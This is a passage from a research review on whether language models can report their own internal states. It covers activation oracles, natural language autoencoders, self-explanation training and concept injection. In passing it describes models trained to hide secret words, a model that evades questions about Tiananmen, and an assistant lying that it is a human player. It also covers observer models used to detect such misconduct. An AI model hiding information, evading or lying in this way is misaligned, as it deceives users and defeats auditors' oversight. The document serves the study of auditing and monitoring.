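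Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replied by training verbalizers, or oracles, on about a million examples from a much wider range of tasks. In some examples, the oracle answered questions about hidden instructions, as in LIT. In others, it judged whether a statement was true or whether a film review was positive, or predicted the words just before or after the ones whose activations it had received. All of the activations came from an unmodified target model. The researchers then used the oracle on fine-tuned copies of that target without more training, so its own training could not have taught it the facts the copies had learned.

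The original PersonaQA was not public, so they rebuilt it with 100 invented people and shuffled attributes. An untrained copy of the model, used as the verbalizer, named about 5% of the attributes correctly. After the full training, the oracles for the open models reached about 14%. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although the extra training tasks made no clear difference for that model. These figures are not directly comparable with the zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy, because the answers here were real words. LIT's average of about 4% on Li and colleagues' shuffled version is a closer comparison, but the people and most of the models were different.

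The prompt contained only a name, and the names gave no clue to the answers, so the improvement from 5% to 14% is evidence that some information passed from the target's weights through its activations to the oracle. But the oracle was still wrong about six times in seven. An auditor would not have needed it, because the fine-tuned models answered correctly over 80% of the time when the researchers asked them open questions about these people.

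The case for an oracle is stronger when the model will not answer. Researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, in which each copy hints at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. They also tested two other kinds of secret. On two of the three kinds, the oracle matched or beat the best method that did not use internals, which was to have the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is".

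### The same words in different circumstances

The oracles' training may also have taught them to recover text. In about 600,000 of the million training examples, the oracle had to identify words near an activation's position. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) suspected in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that many apparent insights were "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructed the nearby words and answered from those.

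One test used pairs of problems. One version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while the other gave only its floor area, so the model lacked information it needed. The test used 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning about such problems, like "That means we only need to", that could appear in either version. The oracle received the activations for each phrase and had to say whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and when nothing was missing, it still reported missing information 59% of the time.

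The researchers also edited earlier steps in a model's reasoning so that it would change course for a different reason. They then gave the oracle the activations from later words that they had left unchanged. In one example, they replaced an algebraic check of 17 × 23 = 391 with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to digits, but "units digit" appeared in the text immediately before the chosen words. Across 15 edited cases, whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before those words.

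Li and colleagues' problem of shared knowledge also affected another experiment. The target was Qwen3, a Chinese model that has information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre but evades questions about it. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it had the same information. When asked what the target was withholding, the oracle sometimes revealed more without the target's activations than with them, apparently because its training had made it less evasive. Running a verbalizer without activations is an easy control, and here it showed that the revealed information could have come from the oracle.

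One result favoured the oracles. When the researchers added a slight "pirate" signal to the model's activations, its text stayed almost the same. Another language model that read the text did not detect the change, but the oracle did, and it could hardly have done so by recovering the words.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of the poor performance to scoring. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, so on one sycophancy test an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases than in the others, and its AUC was 0.83. Giving the oracle more activations also helped. On questions about why a model was about to change course, an oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when given only the final activation and 2.10 when given the last 50, which was better than Qwen3-8B did with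 the full text.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training so that text inversion would help less. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Together with other changes, this raised the oracles' score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They report that the improved oracles still often make things up, and that a person can often learn as much by reading the chain of thought.

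### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Activation Oracles are trained on questions with known answers, and those answers mostly come from texts. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are trained without such questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation into a short passage of prose, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that prose alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the verbalizer's reward.

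Repeating the prompt might earn a high reward, as an ideal description would, because the reconstructor is a truncated copy of the target and could compute much the same activation from the same text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, list verbatim repetition of the context among the ways to satisfy the training goal without saying anything useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all five of the tests they used to track progress. Their use of the tests to compare NLAs is reasonable, but the scores are not evidence of privileged information.

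In one intervention, Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line, before Opus had written the second, mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to Opus's activations at the same point. About half the time, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This links the description to something that affected what Opus wrote, even though a reader might have guessed "rabbit" from the first line alone.

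The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA may name a source that the text never mentions. General themes are right more often than details, and statements that recur at several neighbouring positions are more trustworthy. Researchers could check these statements only because they concerned the input, and had no such check for statements about what the model was thinking, which are the ones an auditor wants. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) finds that more training makes NLA descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported detail.

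### One text, three secrets

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closest to the test of holding the input fixed and changing the model. They used four open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, for which NLAs had been published, and three copies of each model fine-tuned to play Taboo with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They gave all three copies the same messages, which contained none of the secret words, and left the verbalizer unchanged.

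At positions where the text was identical for all three copies, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this difference, because the text and the verbalizer were the same for every copy. The difference must have come from the activations, which makes this much stronger evidence than a high score on currencies or constellations.

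This evidence still comes from an unusual kind of model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's activations, which simple tools can detect in the first few words of unrelated text. A model trained for one secret word may therefore be far easier to read than a model that learned a fact somewhere among trillions of words. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by using Taboo models whose training data was 90% ordinary conversation.

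The secret is also privileged only relative to some observers. Someone who reads only the prompt cannot know it, but these models give hints, and a person who plays the game for a few rounds may well guess "moon".

The choice of verbalizer also matters, and one more closely related to the target model is not always better. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, an oracle built on top of a model trained to keep a word secret rarely recovered that word, presumably because it inherited the training not to say it. Other explainers that share the target's weights may also fail to report what the target was trained to withhold.

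### Compared with a good reader

A description that draws on the activations may still tell a capable reader nothing new, but in one experiment such descriptions were more useful than the text itself. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B estimate the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. The model worked separately from the text and from NLA descriptions of its own activations as it processed the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request. The activations therefore contained information about the writers that Qwen3-8B could not report reliably when asked.

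Claude Opus 4.8, however, did much better from the text alone. The essays already contained the clues, and the descriptions put them into a form that a weaker reader could use. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the descriptions added usable information for Qwen3-8B but little for Opus. The result still shows that Qwen3-8B picks up on an author's native language without being able to report it, which even a stronger reader could not learn from the essay alone.

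Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLA descriptions reveal something about the target model itself. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option 30 times in a row and then marked a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge then had to work this out from the NLA description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up, but their judge only had to say whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. On Bazzani and Mossing's harder test, scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the improvements to the NLA helped much. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the square.

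*Would this change your answer?*, whose first author also led the work on Activation Oracles, tested this kind of question on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, was given the original conversation and a proposed edit, such as this renaming, and judged whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult an Activation Oracle, an NLA, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labelled features.

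None of these tools improved on reading the conversation alone, whether the target was Gemma or Qwen3-8B. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor did not change this, and neither did an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The predictor took the tools into account, but they misled it about as often as they corrected it.

The predictors were far more capable than the targets, so they may have inferred from the conversation most of what they could have learned from the activations. In the secret-word experiments, by contrast, the relevant information could not be inferred from the prompt. That difference probably explains much of why the same tools succeed on planted secrets and fail on ordinary behaviour. But the descriptions also rarely made the causal claims that the predictor needed. They usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and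 the behaviour in question, but for edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

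## Can a model be trained to explain its own computations better than others can?

Most verbalizers learn from questions about text, and their descriptions often repeat that text. A more direct approach is to run experiments on the target model, put the results into words, and train an explainer to predict them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025; not the team that invented Alice) did this with three kinds of experiment to test whether a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than a different model with the same training.

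The target model stayed unchanged throughout, so a model "explaining itself" here means a fine-tuned copy explaining the original, and the two differ slightly. An advantage of keeping the target fixed is that the correct answers do not go out of date during training, as they did when Blandfort and Pawar's models changed their behaviour while learning to describe it.

### Where the correct answers come from

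The main task was to describe what a feature represents. A feature is a direction in the target's activations, a pattern of numbers that tends to appear with one kind of text. For example, "city names" is a good description of a feature that is most active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris". Automated tools had already labelled the features of Llama 3.1 8B by summarising the texts that activated each one most. Li, Guo and colleagues put a feature's numbers into the explainer's prompt in place of a word, asked what it meant, and trained the explainer to produce the label. They then tested it on 1,550 features it had not seen.

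Such labels contain mistakes, so the researchers also scored descriptions without relying on them. They had a separate model use each description to predict how active the feature would be on every word of a text, then compared its predictions with the real activations. The trained explainer's descriptions produced more accurate predictions than the labels did. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "rather than". Its label mentions technical terms from computing, while the explainer described phrases that compare or contrast ideas. The researchers also examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero for disagreeing with the label, and attributed about 44% of these disagreements to a poor label.

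Another task tested whether the explainer could identify which parts of the target's computation affect its answer. Suppose the target receives "Rome is the capital of", with a list of possible answers, and replies "Italy". The researchers then run it on "Paris is the capital of", copy its activations for one word, and insert them at the same place in the Rome computation. If the answer becomes "France", those activations carried information that affected the answer. This technique is called activation patching. The explainer receives the Rome prompt, the inserted activations and their location, but not the Paris prompt, and must say whether the target's answer would change and what it would be.

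In the last task, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded the target's answer with and without it. The explainer was given the question and the hint, and had to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and which answer the target would give without it.

The table shows how often explainers got both parts exactly right:

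| Task | Target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama) | 5.0% |
| Activation patching | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% (Qwen) | 3.2% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama) | 8.9% |
| Removing a hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% (Qwen) | 8.1% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Since both models had this advantage, it can't just mean that one is better at explaining. Training also made a large difference. Before training, Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although the answer changed for two-thirds of the test questions.

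Llama 3.1 8B again described its own features better than Qwen described them, and it needed far fewer examples to learn. Trained on 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of those available, Llama reached 71% of its final score when a judge compared its descriptions with the labels, and 80% when the researchers checked them against the real activations. Qwen reached 35% and 24% of its own final scores, which were lower than Llama's. Needing fewer examples matters in practice because labelling features is expensive.

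### A shared format for activations

Llama 3.1 8B described its own features well, but Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, described them about as well. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further for conversation was a few points behind. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, although it is a far more capable model from the same family.

The order follows how similar the models' activations are. When Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B read the same text, their activations are about 97% similar by one measure. The figure is 85% for the conversational version and 21% for the 70B model, even after a conversion that makes its activations comparable. Li, Guo and colleagues concluded that this similarity predicts how good an explainer will be.

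They tested this idea by changing how they converted Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the 70B model, whose own activations are twice as long. At first the conversion started from random numbers, and the 70B model had to learn it along with the task. The researchers then trained the conversion beforehand to turn the 8B model's activations for a text into the 70B model's own activations for that text. The 70B model's scores rose by 14% on unseen features and to 2.7 times their earlier level on whole activations. The new conversion put the activations in a form the 70B model could interpret, without teaching it anything new about how the 8B model behaves.

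A result with Google's Gemma 2 9B is even harder to reconcile with the original hypothesis. Gemma's descriptions of its own features scored 43.5%, but the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions scored 57.1% on the same features, and Llama scored 34.5%. The best explainer was therefore a closely related model, probably because it had nearly the same activations and was better at following instructions.

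On the feature task, every explainer received the activations, so "privileged access" in these experiments can mean being better able to use evidence that every explainer has. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the activations contained the same information for all of them, but a model that computes in the same format could use more of it. A closely related model may therefore share the explained model's advantage, while a model that computes in a different format would need a way to translate the activations.

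Song and colleagues' definition would therefore not count the feature descriptions as introspection, because Llama 3 8B, a third party, does equally well with the same amount of computation. If Qwen were the only possible third party, the definition would count them. Singh and colleagues make the related point that everything a language model does involves its activations, so a question about an activation may require only the model's ordinary processing. For example, a model that judges the sentiment of a review uses its internal representation of sentiment, but nobody takes that as a sign of introspection.

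The method is still just as useful to a developer, who normally has both the target model and several closely related ones. These findings suggest choosing an explainer based on how similar its activations are to the target's, rather than on its size.

### How much do the explainers read from the activations?

The shared format can't explain all of the advantage on activation patching, because much of that advantage remains without the inserted activations. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen to explain itself on the patching task without showing it those activations, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still well above the 54.1% that Llama scored when explaining Qwen with them. Llama likewise explained itself better without the activations (45.2%) than Qwen explained it with them (41.7%).

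Qwen probably had an advantage because it could predict its own answers. If a patch has no effect, the correct explanation must include the unchanged answer. A copy of Qwen can produce that answer by completing the Rome prompt as usual, whereas Llama has to predict Qwen's answers, including the wrong ones.

The hint task allows the same shortcut. The explainer must name the answer the target would give without the hint, and a copy of the target can find it by ignoring the hint and answering the question. Binder and colleagues had designed their questions to prevent this shortcut. Two ordinary outputs, the target's answers with and without the hint, fully determine the correct explanation, and anyone who can run the target twice can get both.

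Qwen correctly named its own answer without the hint in 90.6% of its explanations, while Llama named Qwen's correctly 71.6% of the time. On whether the hint made a difference, Qwen scored 87.0 on itself and Llama scored 70.5 on Qwen, measured by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. But when Llama was the target, the gap on that question was only 74.2 to 71.3. A model can also answer that question by simulation, working out the answers with and without the hint and comparing them.

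This is still a form of privileged access relative to someone who has only the question and the hint, and it improves on models that deny having used a hint. But the models may have learned something closer to predicting their answers than to describing how they reach them.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

To get closer to the reasons for a decision, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that they could not have guessed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of purchase. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. The two condos on offer always differed in the same five respects, including floor area and ceiling height, and Macbeth gave each a random weight between −100 and 100. He was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. (Atkinson and colleagues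 later used much the same design, with Gregor Samsa and his washing machine.)

The models saw 50 choices for each character but never saw the weights. The researchers then had the models make another 50 choices per character and used these to estimate the weights they had learned. They asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute in separate conversations, so that the models could not work out the weights by looking back at their choices.

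| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | .10 | −.01 |
| After learning the preferences | .54 | .50 |
| After also practising reports | .74 | .75 |

The figures are correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights that fitted their choices. The original models' near-zero correlations rule out common sense as an explanation. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. A correlation of .54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and .75 means about 56%. The best comparable result in people is a correlation of about .80.

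Practice also helped with preferences that the researchers had not created. When the models chose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, they had to rely on what they already thought each would like. Here the correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for the smaller model. This is good evidence that the training did more than teach the models to recite particular weights. It is weaker evidence of inside knowledge, because common sense could now explain the result. Another model might guess equally well what people look for in a cereal, and practice could have made the trained models better at expressing such guesses as numbers.

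The study leaves open how a model arrives at a correct report about Macbeth. When asked, the model might use the same process it uses to choose condos. Or fine-tuning might have taught it both to choose low ceilings for Macbeth and to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The report would then rely on stored self-knowledge, and the model could give it without using the process that makes the choices, just as a person can know that she takes milk in her tea without imagining the taste.

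Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and Singh and colleagues note that stored knowledge could account for the reports. Researchers could distinguish introspection from stored knowledge by altering the process behind a model's choices, without training it on any new choices, and checking whether its reports change to match. If the reports come from stored knowledge, they would probably lag behind the change.

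The study also has no outside observer, although the researchers could have added one by comparing the smaller model's reports with the larger model's choices. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned from the same 5,000 choices, and both came close to the intended weights, with correlations of .84 and .87. Since their preferences were so similar, each model's reports would probably have described the other's choices nearly as well as its own. In that case, the accuracy of the reports would show that a model can describe what it has learned from examples, but not that it has information about itself that another model trained on the same examples lacks.

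### The same two models, the opposite result

*Would this change your answer?* made the missing comparison between the target model and other models on ordinary behaviour, and found no advantage for the target. The August 2026 study used its experiments on unplanned behaviour, such as Gemma's mistake about code with inputs named "max" and "min", as training data. These experiments came from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a method in which an investigating model looks for an odd response, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. An edit counts as having an effect if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is at most 15 points.

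The researchers showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit to the prompt and trained it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the edit would change its behaviour. Its predictions improved on new conversations and on questions about hints, which the training had not included. In one test, users asked who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and gave their own opinion. After training, Qwen3 8B recognised 82% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer, with 9% false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations, recognised 67% with 12% false alarms. But when the hints were suggested answers to exam questions, Qwen's false alarm rate rose to 53%, compared with 10% for Opus.

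Before training, Qwen3 8B said "Yes" to nearly every question about whether a hint mattered, but in Li, Guo and colleagues' experiment it nearly always said that its answer would stay the same. An untrained model's answer to such a question may therefore depend more on how the experimenter asks it than on what the hint did.

The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples about Qwen or the same number about Llama, producing four trained models. They tested the models on about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims about each target. Qwen and Llama each predicted the effects of edits on the other model as well as that model did itself. All four trained models performed nearly as well as Opus, which had not been trained on either target.

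This conflicts with Li, Guo and colleagues' result on the same pair of models, and the researchers say they are uncertain why. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues, hint task | *Would this change your answer?* |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to predict | One letter | Usually a long, open-ended response |
| Change to the prompt | Removing a hint | Many kinds of edit |
| What the explainer sees | The question and the hint | The conversation, including the target's response, and a description of the edit |
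| What it must say | Whether the answer changes, and the answer without the hint | Yes or no |
| Training examples per target | 12,642 | 23,944 |
| Advantage for the target | 7 to 25 points | None |

The most likely explanation is that self-simulation helps in the hint task but not in the CHIVE task. In a single calculation, a copy of Qwen can work out which letter Qwen would choose, but it can't work out a long response to an edited prompt that it knows only from a description. Binder and colleagues' models also had no advantage when the response was long. CHIVE also shows the outsider how the target responded to the original prompt, which the outsider in the hint task had to guess.

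The yes-or-no format may also matter, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen also had a large advantage on the yes-or-no part of the hint task. The measures differ too. With Qwen as the target, the gap was 25 points when explainers had to get both parts exactly right, but at most 19 on either part alone.

*Would this change your answer?* offers two other possibilities. One is that these effects are fragile: Binder and colleagues found no advantage for Llama when they asked whether it would give in to "Are you sure?" The other is that privileged access helps only after a model has learned how the target generally behaves, which takes longer when the behaviours are varied. If so, more training data might reveal an advantage. But on feature descriptions, the target's advantage was greatest when training data was scarce. That is a different task, so the result doesn't settle the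 matter, but it gives little reason to expect an advantage to appear only with more data.

Training also changes the model, so it may end up describing an earlier version of itself. The researchers trained another version of Qwen with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. This kept the model's ordinary responses almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions.

A simple experiment could narrow the disagreement. It would repeat the hint task, but show both explainers the answer the target gave with the hint and ask only whether that answer would change without it. If the gap between the explainers remained, self-simulation of the original answer would not be enough to explain it. The CHIVE paper tested trained models on hints, but compared Qwen with Llama only on the broader collection.

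Predicting the effect of a given edit has limited practical value, because anyone with access to the model can try the edit. An explanation is more useful if it names a cause the reader had not thought of. When the researchers trained models to write such explanations, the results were mixed. A very large Qwen model's accuracy at identifying when a hint had influenced it rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but Qwen3 8B did not improve. The trained models' explanations of other behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, often with confident but false claims that a specific edit would matter.

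### A separate role for reporting

The best result for a model trained to report on itself comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, published in November 2026. The paper adds an observer role to conversations between a user and an assistant. The same model, Qwen3.6 27B, plays both the assistant and the observer, but training rewards the observer only for accurate answers about the assistant.

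Some of the training questions are about what the assistant will do next, and others are about a response it has already given. For the second kind, the researchers told the assistant to adopt some manner, such as that of a disappointed museum educator, and then deleted the instruction from the example. The observer had to answer questions about the response, such as whether it did what the user had asked.

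The observer's mean AUC of 0.907 on tests of misconduct was far above the scores of the two larger outside models trained on the same data, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super. Training a model to report in its ordinary role as the assistant gave 0.877, so keeping the roles apart helped a little. (The paper's main text gives Inkling-Small's mean as 0.684, but its detailed results give 0.663 at best.)

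But the two outsiders did badly even where they needed no inside information. In one test, they had to judge whether the assistant lied when, for example, it told a fellow player in an online game that it was a "real, flesh-and-blood player" living in Singapore. Anyone who knows that the assistant is an AI can see the lie. GLM-5.3, a more capable model without observer training, scored 0.995 by reading the conversations. The trained outsiders scored between 0.52 and 0.63, not much better than guessing.

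The trained outsiders may have been unable to use the information they were given, because of their training or the way the researchers read off their answers. Another sign of this is that the researchers calculated scores from the probability each model gave to the permitted answers, and on part of another test Inkling-Small always gave those answers less than 95% of its probability in total. The large gap between the observer and the trained outsiders is therefore weak evidence of privileged access. The observer's lead over GLM-5.3, which scored 0.828, is a better guide, although GLM-5.3 had not trained on examples of the assistant's behaviour. Even that lead disappeared when both models reasoned before stating a probability, with the observer scoring 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scoring 0.822. The observer may have lost some accuracy because it had to express its judgement as a single percentage.

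A different test gives clearer evidence that the model has an advantage. Each method was given only the user's message and had to choose the best description of the upcoming response from several options. The questions covered details such as how the response would open and which example it would use.

| Method | All questions | Which example or value the response names |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle for the same model | 0.71 | 0.71 |
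| Trained observer | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Assistant, without observer training | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.3, without observer training | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Outside model with observer training | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The assistant predicted its own responses better than either outsider did before it had any training as an observer. Its lead was largest when predicting which example it would name, and training did not improve those predictions. This is what one would expect if the assistant were simulating itself. The Activation Oracle did best, but it had been trained to predict the model's behaviour from its activations, so its lead over the observer may reflect more practice at this kind of question.

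Observer training also improved the assistant's own answers to questions about its conduct, though the researchers had not aimed for this. The mean AUC of those answers rose from 0.776 to 0.892. GLM-5.3's score on the newly trained assistant's conversations rose only from 0.828 to 0.848, so the assistant's behaviour had probably not become much more transparent to an outside reader. The ability to report may have spread from the observer to the assistant, which is plausible because they share weights, but the researchers could not establish the cause. They caution that the observer may have learned to model the assistant's behaviour as an outsider would, without describing any internal state that the assistant's outputs don't already reflect.

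## Can a model report an internal state that the text does not give away?

A model that describes its own behavior accurately may be relying only on the conversation, which an outsider could also read. To rule this out, an experimenter needs an internal state that the conversation does not reveal. Some researchers have computed a quantity from a model's activations and asked the model to predict it, but these quantities turned out to be largely predictable from the text. Others have altered the activations and asked the model whether it noticed. The text does not reveal these alterations, but it is less clear what a model is reporting when it notices one.

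### Labels computed from activations

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) borrowed an idea from biofeedback, in which people watch live readings from their own bodies. They gave a model short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and trained a probe to tell from the activations whether the action was wrong. They labelled each sentence according to whether the probe's output was high or low. They then showed the model some labelled sentences in a fresh prompt and asked it to label others. The model succeeded, and because the labels came from its own activations, they took this as evidence that it could monitor those activations.

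Singh and colleagues pointed out that the model could succeed just by judging the sentences. A probe trained to separate right from wrong will mostly give kind actions one label and cruel actions the other, and a model can learn that pattern from the examples. To remove the pattern, Singh and colleagues shuffled the right-or-wrong labels before training the probe, so that it measured an arbitrary direction in the activations. A model that could read its activations could still, in principle, predict the probe's labels, but judging the sentences would no longer help. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from well above chance to about what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. A larger Llama and a Qwen model gave similar results.

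This removes the reason for thinking that the original task required the models to have access to their activations. It doesn't prove that they lack such access, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few hundred examples even for a system that can read it.

Besides the labels from a moral probe, Ji-An and colleagues had used labels based on principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. Each label recorded where a sentence fell along one of these directions. These labels look harder to guess from the text, since nobody has said what the directions mean. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on the sentences' embeddings, the numbers a model looks up for each token before it begins processing the sentence. They averaged the embeddings over the whole sentence, which discards even the order of the words. The probes predicted the labels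 at least as well as the models did.

They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) of conflicts between what a model learned in training and what a prompt claims. For example, the model learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt presents evidence for Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how easily each city's name could be decoded from the model's activations, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. Gemma 3 27B predicted it correctly 48% of the time for the true answer and 42% for the false one. A probe that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", without the question or the evidence, was correct 57% and 50% of the time. For Llama 3 70B, the probe was only 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate than the model.

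The comparison shows that two names are enough to do the task as well as the models did. It doesn't show that the probe is the better method, because the probe learned from 450 examples and the models from 30. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe uses how common the names are, which affects both how well a model recalls a fact and how easily a prompt changes its answer.

Labels computed from activations therefore need the same check as verbalizers. An input-only baseline should fail to predict them, and here it succeeded.

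### Keeping the sentence fixed

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations. When they asked a model to write a sentence that would earn a given label, the probe's output moved in the right direction. But a model that writes about helping people will have activations typical of sentences about helping people. In another version, the researchers replaced the model's sentence with a fixed one, but Aoki and colleagues object that the activations could still reflect the sentence the model had been planning to write.

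In one experiment, researchers told models to repeat one neutral sentence for 50 turns and to get the highest score they could, on a scale from 0 to 100 shown after each turn. They did not tell the models that the score came from a probe of their activations. Some sessions rewarded more positive activations, some rewarded the opposite, and some gave random scores. The models repeated the sentence correctly about 94% of the time, so someone reading the conversation could not tell which quality was earning the points.

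For sentiment at the middle layer, the probe's output rose over the session whichever quality earned points, even when the scores were random. Rewarding a quality produced significantly more of it than rewarding its opposite in 45 of 120 settings, but the effects were always below half a standard deviation on the probe's scale. The difference was significant in 24 of the 40 settings for sentiment and only 8 of the 40 for truth. Qwen3 8B had significant effects in 19 of its 30 settings, and the larger Qwen3 32B in 6.

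The scores themselves may explain part of the sentiment result. When a session gives high scores to positive activations, a sentence that already registers as positive scores well, and the high scores make the text of the conversation more positive. The model's activations could become more positive in response to that text, without any attempt to control them.

Lindsey found a clearer effect with an easier task. He told models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations resembled the pattern for that word more closely than when he told them not to think about it. This is a form of control over internal states, but the prompt names the word, so the model doesn't have to discover anything about those states.

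### Concept injection

In his best-known experiment, Lindsey gave Claude models an internal state that the text didn't mention. He prompted a model with "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", and recorded the activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector that represents bread. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to the activations at one layer while the model read the question and replied. On control trials, he added nothing.

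A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect something before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials, which is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

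The experiment gives the model privileged access by design, at least relative to an observer who reads the text. Both kinds of trial begin with exactly the same words, so this observer can only guess which is which. If the model's answer distinguishes them, the difference must have come from its activations. The experimenter also knows the right answer, because he decides when to inject the vector. If half the trials contain an injection, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the model answers "yes" on 20% of injection trials and never on the others, its answer removes about 0.11 bits of that uncertainty on average. A "yes" shows that a vector was injected, while a "no" leaves odds of five to four that none was.

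Most trials failed, and how they failed depended on the strength of the injection. The model usually did not detect weak injections. Very strong ones dominated the reply, so that a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At intermediate strengths, a model could deny the injection while showing its effects. With "ocean" injected, one reply denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

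Even a successful reply can be checked only on whether it detects the injection and names the right concept. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 named the concept but also mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper and described a sudden awareness, and there is no known right answer to compare those details with.

### Does "yes" mean that the model noticed?

A model's answer can depend on an injected vector without being a report of it. Suppose any strong vector made a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Its "yes" would still carry information about whether a vector had been injected, just as the reports of the model that always names the wrong washing-machine rule carry information, but it would not describe the model's internal state.

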